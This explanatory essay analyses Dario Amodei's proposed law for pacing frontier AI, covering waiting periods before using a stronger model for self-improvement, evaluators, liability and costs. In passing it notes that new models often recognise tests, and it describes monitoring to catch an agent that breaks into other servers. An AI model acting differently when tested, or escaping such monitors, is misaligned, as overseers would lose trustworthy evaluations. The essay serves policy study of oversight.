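Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of a law for frontier AI companies on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he wants companies to slow down enough to proceed safely.

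Amodei's proposed law would require a company to assess a new frontier model's risks when it starts training the model, when it starts using it internally, and when it releases it. The company would have to disclose serious incidents caused by the model. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Every frontier company would have to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Smaller companies would be exempt.

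These requirements would fill most of the gaps that Kwon and Casper found. The developer would have to assess risk at a definite moment, whether or not its internal use was extensive, and the government could act before release.

The fourth proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. Amodei sees this as a spectrum. At one end are routine jobs such as writing code that filters data, for which Anthropic has long used models. At the other end, each model would build the next without human involvement. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should allow it. He therefore proposes that nobody use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. The wait would give people time to study the model, and a government agency could extend it.

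Finally, Amodei wants the law to control the pace of the whole industry. The law could limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, but he prefers to block any model that reaches a certain level of capability without a matching improvement in safety. ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) reports his reasoning that blocking such models would give companies a direct incentive to make them safer, whereas a compute limit would only slow companies down.

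Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees on this point and favours limits on computing. Inspectors can check such a limit by counting chips, and a developer can't satisfy it by doing well on a test, but it applies equally to careful and reckless companies. Amodei's proposal rewards careful companies if the tests work, though they may not, because the newest models often recognise tests. He also proposes no actual thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency, so much of the difficult work remains.

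### Anthropic's own steps

Anthropic has begun to follow a weaker version of these rules. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Anthropic used the time to put more people on security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that figure doesn't show how many of them mattered. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that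 dozens of technical staff have moved to safety work, mainly from the reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams, and that more than 100 others will follow. The most sensitive models must now run on computers that few employees can access.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Tech Trenches' personal blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* says the pause applies to some newer models and will last until the company gets better at detecting misuse.

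Risk could build up inside a company while it holds back a release. Anthropic has done something about this, since The Straits Times reports that it also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. But the 14-day rule expires whether or not the company has released the model. From day 15, Anthropic's staff could use a withheld model to develop its successor for as long as they liked, while nobody outside the company had access to it. A better rule would start the clock when the model passed its safety checks.

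There are other ways around the rule. Read literally, it applies only once training ends, so researchers could still use an unfinished version of the model. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, which could encourage companies to improve them in many small steps. The exemption for safety research is also hard to police. A method that helps a model find mistakes in code could both make AI safer and speed up the next model, and as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic decides whether such work counts as safety research. There is no evidence that Anthropic has used any of these workarounds.

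### How much time a wait buys

A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the older model. Suppose a new model would make research *g* times as fast, and the company has to wait *w* days before using it. The work done during the wait would have taken *w*/*g* days with the new model, so the company loses

*w*(1 − 1/*g*)

days. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a 75-day wait costs 25 days and a 14-day wait costs less than five. Over three generations of models, the losses add up to 75 days and 14 days.

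Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use a far more detailed model and get results of a similar size. If, starting in January 2027, every incremental improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days, AI would take over AI research completely about two months later than it otherwise would, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. With Anthropic's 14-day rule, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. These figures are medians of very wide ranges and depend on a contested theory of how quickly AI will improve itself.

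In the same model, the six-week delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research at Anthropic continues during the delay, so the training run presumably starts with better methods than it would have had in November. The delay may still have other benefits that a forecast of capabilities doesn't include. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect the weights properly, theft becomes less likely for the whole life of the model.

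The wait matters more as AI does more of the research. According to The Straits Times, METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is close to the doubling of AI progress that Anthropic's safety policy uses as a threshold, though METR and the policy may not measure the same thing.

### Evaluators inside the company

Someone has to verify that a company follows its rules. The blog Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic delayed anything, because they never saw its original November date and won't see the day training starts. Anthropic did mention a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares. A false statement there could lead to legal trouble, so the blogger accepts that the schedule changed in some way.

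An evaluator working inside the company could check most of this from its records of which model ran which job. Amodei suggested this arrangement in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Under his proposal, as described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, evaluators would have continuing access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could examine how a company trained a model as well as the finished product. They could publish their findings independently, with limited restrictions to protect security and confidential information.

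The first agreements fall somewhat short of this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI are giving evaluators less access than an employee has, to protect their intellectual property. This is a real difficulty, since METR assesses both companies and its staff could learn secrets from one that the other would want. But evaluators who can't read ordinary staff messages may miss warnings like those that preceded the Hugging Face breach.

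*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an article on the conservative opinion site Hot Air, makes the harsher objection that Amodei's law would rely on a network of safety organisations controlled by Anthropic, its investors and its founders' friends. The article is very one-sided, and personal or financial ties are not the same as control. But evaluators can go easy on a company without being corrupt, especially if the company chooses them and could replace them next year.

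Good evidence on how to deal with this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI law could similarly let the regulator choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on every frontier company. Random assignment would be harder, though, because so few organisations are qualified.

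Under the current agreements, even a well-informed, independent evaluator can't stop a model. It can only publish a warning and hope that managers, customers or politicians respond. Amodei takes bank supervision as his example. American bank supervisors can order changes, but they don't always do so in time. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings, about three times as many as its peers, and concluded that supervisors had been too slow to force it to act.

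AI incidents develop much faster than bank failures. An agent can do its damage within hours, so the person who stops it will nearly always be an employee. The government's power to block a model is more useful for slower decisions, such as whether to start a training run.

### Liability at any stage

A court can also make a company pay for harm after it happens, whatever the stage of development. Hugging Face's losses would have been the same whether the models were in testing, internal use or release, so a company that could be sued for them would gain nothing by moving the risk to another stage. California's suit against OpenAI relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, which doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had released a model.

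Steven Shavell compared liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, as AI developers usually do. It is also cheap to administer, since courts get involved only after an accident. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the damage it might do, or would probably escape a lawsuit.

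Both problems apply to AI. A safeguard that costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points prevents $500 million of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But a company with only $100 billion to lose saves just $50 million in expected payments and won't buy it unless a rule requires it to. The largest developers have more to lose. Hot Air puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, though much of such developers' value would disappear after a catastrophe. Developers may also escape lawsuits, because a victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, and it would be hard to prove that a stolen model caused an epidemic.

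Shavell therefore recommended using both regulation and liability. He argued that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, because a protected company would have no reason to do more than the rules require. Amodei, as quoted by thezvi, also wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation.

Medical devices provide some evidence for this. In *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers compared kinds of device that the FDA had moved to a lighter category of regulation with kinds it hadn't. After the change, more companies entered the market, many of them small or inexperienced, and they invented more. Serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices did not measurably increase, and for some kinds of device they fell. Rogers suggests that the companies paid more attention to safety because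 lighter regulation exposed them to more lawsuits. American law does have this effect in some cases. In 2008 the Supreme Court barred most state lawsuits over the design of devices with full FDA approval, but patients can generally still sue over devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

This is nearly the opposite of the displacement that worries supporters of strict AI rules, since loosening the check before sale may have made companies more careful. The study doesn't show that AI needs no checks before release, because the FDA presumably relaxed its rules for devices it already understood, and a faulty device usually injures its own user, who can identify the manufacturer. But it is a good reason not to let approval under a new AI law replace the right to sue.

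Lawsuits could also make companies more secretive. California's lawsuit draws on incidents that OpenAI itself reported, and a safety case that lists a model's weaknesses would help anyone suing the developer. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring reports, or by limiting how courts may use reports that a company makes promptly and in good faith.

### What the checks would cost

Delay is the most obvious drawback, but its effects depend on which stage is checked. Blocking a release keeps a useful model from everyone who would have benefited from it. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait applies only to research on future models, so a company could sell the new model from the first day. The delay would affect customers later, when the next model arrived a few weeks late. If AI eventually speeds up medical research as much as Amodei expects, those weeks could matter to many patients.

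OpenAI's monitoring system, which checks every token, adds roughly 20% to the computing power used. A developer that applied it to all its training and couldn't buy more chips would have to do about 17% less training (1 − 1/1.2). The extra computing would be expensive for a company that already spends billions on it, but the expense seems reasonable for catching an agent before it breaks into somebody else's servers.

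Unlike monitoring, most paperwork costs about the same however large the company is. Suppose assessments, audits and resident evaluators cost $50 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion, but 10% for one with $500 million, the threshold for a large developer under California's law. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that rules like Amodei's let established companies write the regulations and keep newcomers out of the market.

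Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly solves this problem, since a start-up that makes videos with someone else's model would owe nothing. But the exemption ends when a company starts to compete with the leaders, which might be the worst time to add a large fixed cost. The regulator could charge fees in proportion to revenue and supply standard tests so that companies wouldn't have to design their own.

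More gates also take more of the engineers' time, so a company could document five reviews excellently and have nobody left to watch the agents. thezvi has a related worry that companies could satisfy the rules only on paper. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its own safety policy, and doubts anyone knows how to write a requirement for risk reports that an unwilling company couldn't get around.

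### Too weak or too strong

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day rule so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level once self-improvement takes off. At 14 days each, the waits would total 84 days. The real delay would be shorter because researchers would keep working with older models.

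Lifland is more sympathetic. He supports the risk assessments, the outside tests, the evaluators and the government's power to block a model, and wants a longer waiting period. He mainly disagrees about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. He thinks it will take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so slowing down at home can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an agreement with China. If that failed and China kept racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind. Amodei appears to think good choices at home can make the risks very small. If Lifland is right about the time needed, even perfect checks would only delay a dangerous system.

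Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further by proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would avoid many arguments about test results, but someone would still have to decide whether a model was close enough to superintelligence to be illegal.

Le Pogam's other objection to Amodei's plan is that it gives too much power to the government. He complains that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but says nothing about how to control the officials who could shut it down. Amodei does propose a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing risk is so poor, but he would still rather the government made them than the companies did. A right of appeal and published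 reasons would help, but they would do little for a company that misses six months of a fast-moving market while it appeals.

Voluntary restraint is unlikely to settle any of this. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a federal law to become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Donald Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, so before 2029 such a law would need either his agreement or a two-thirds majority in each house.
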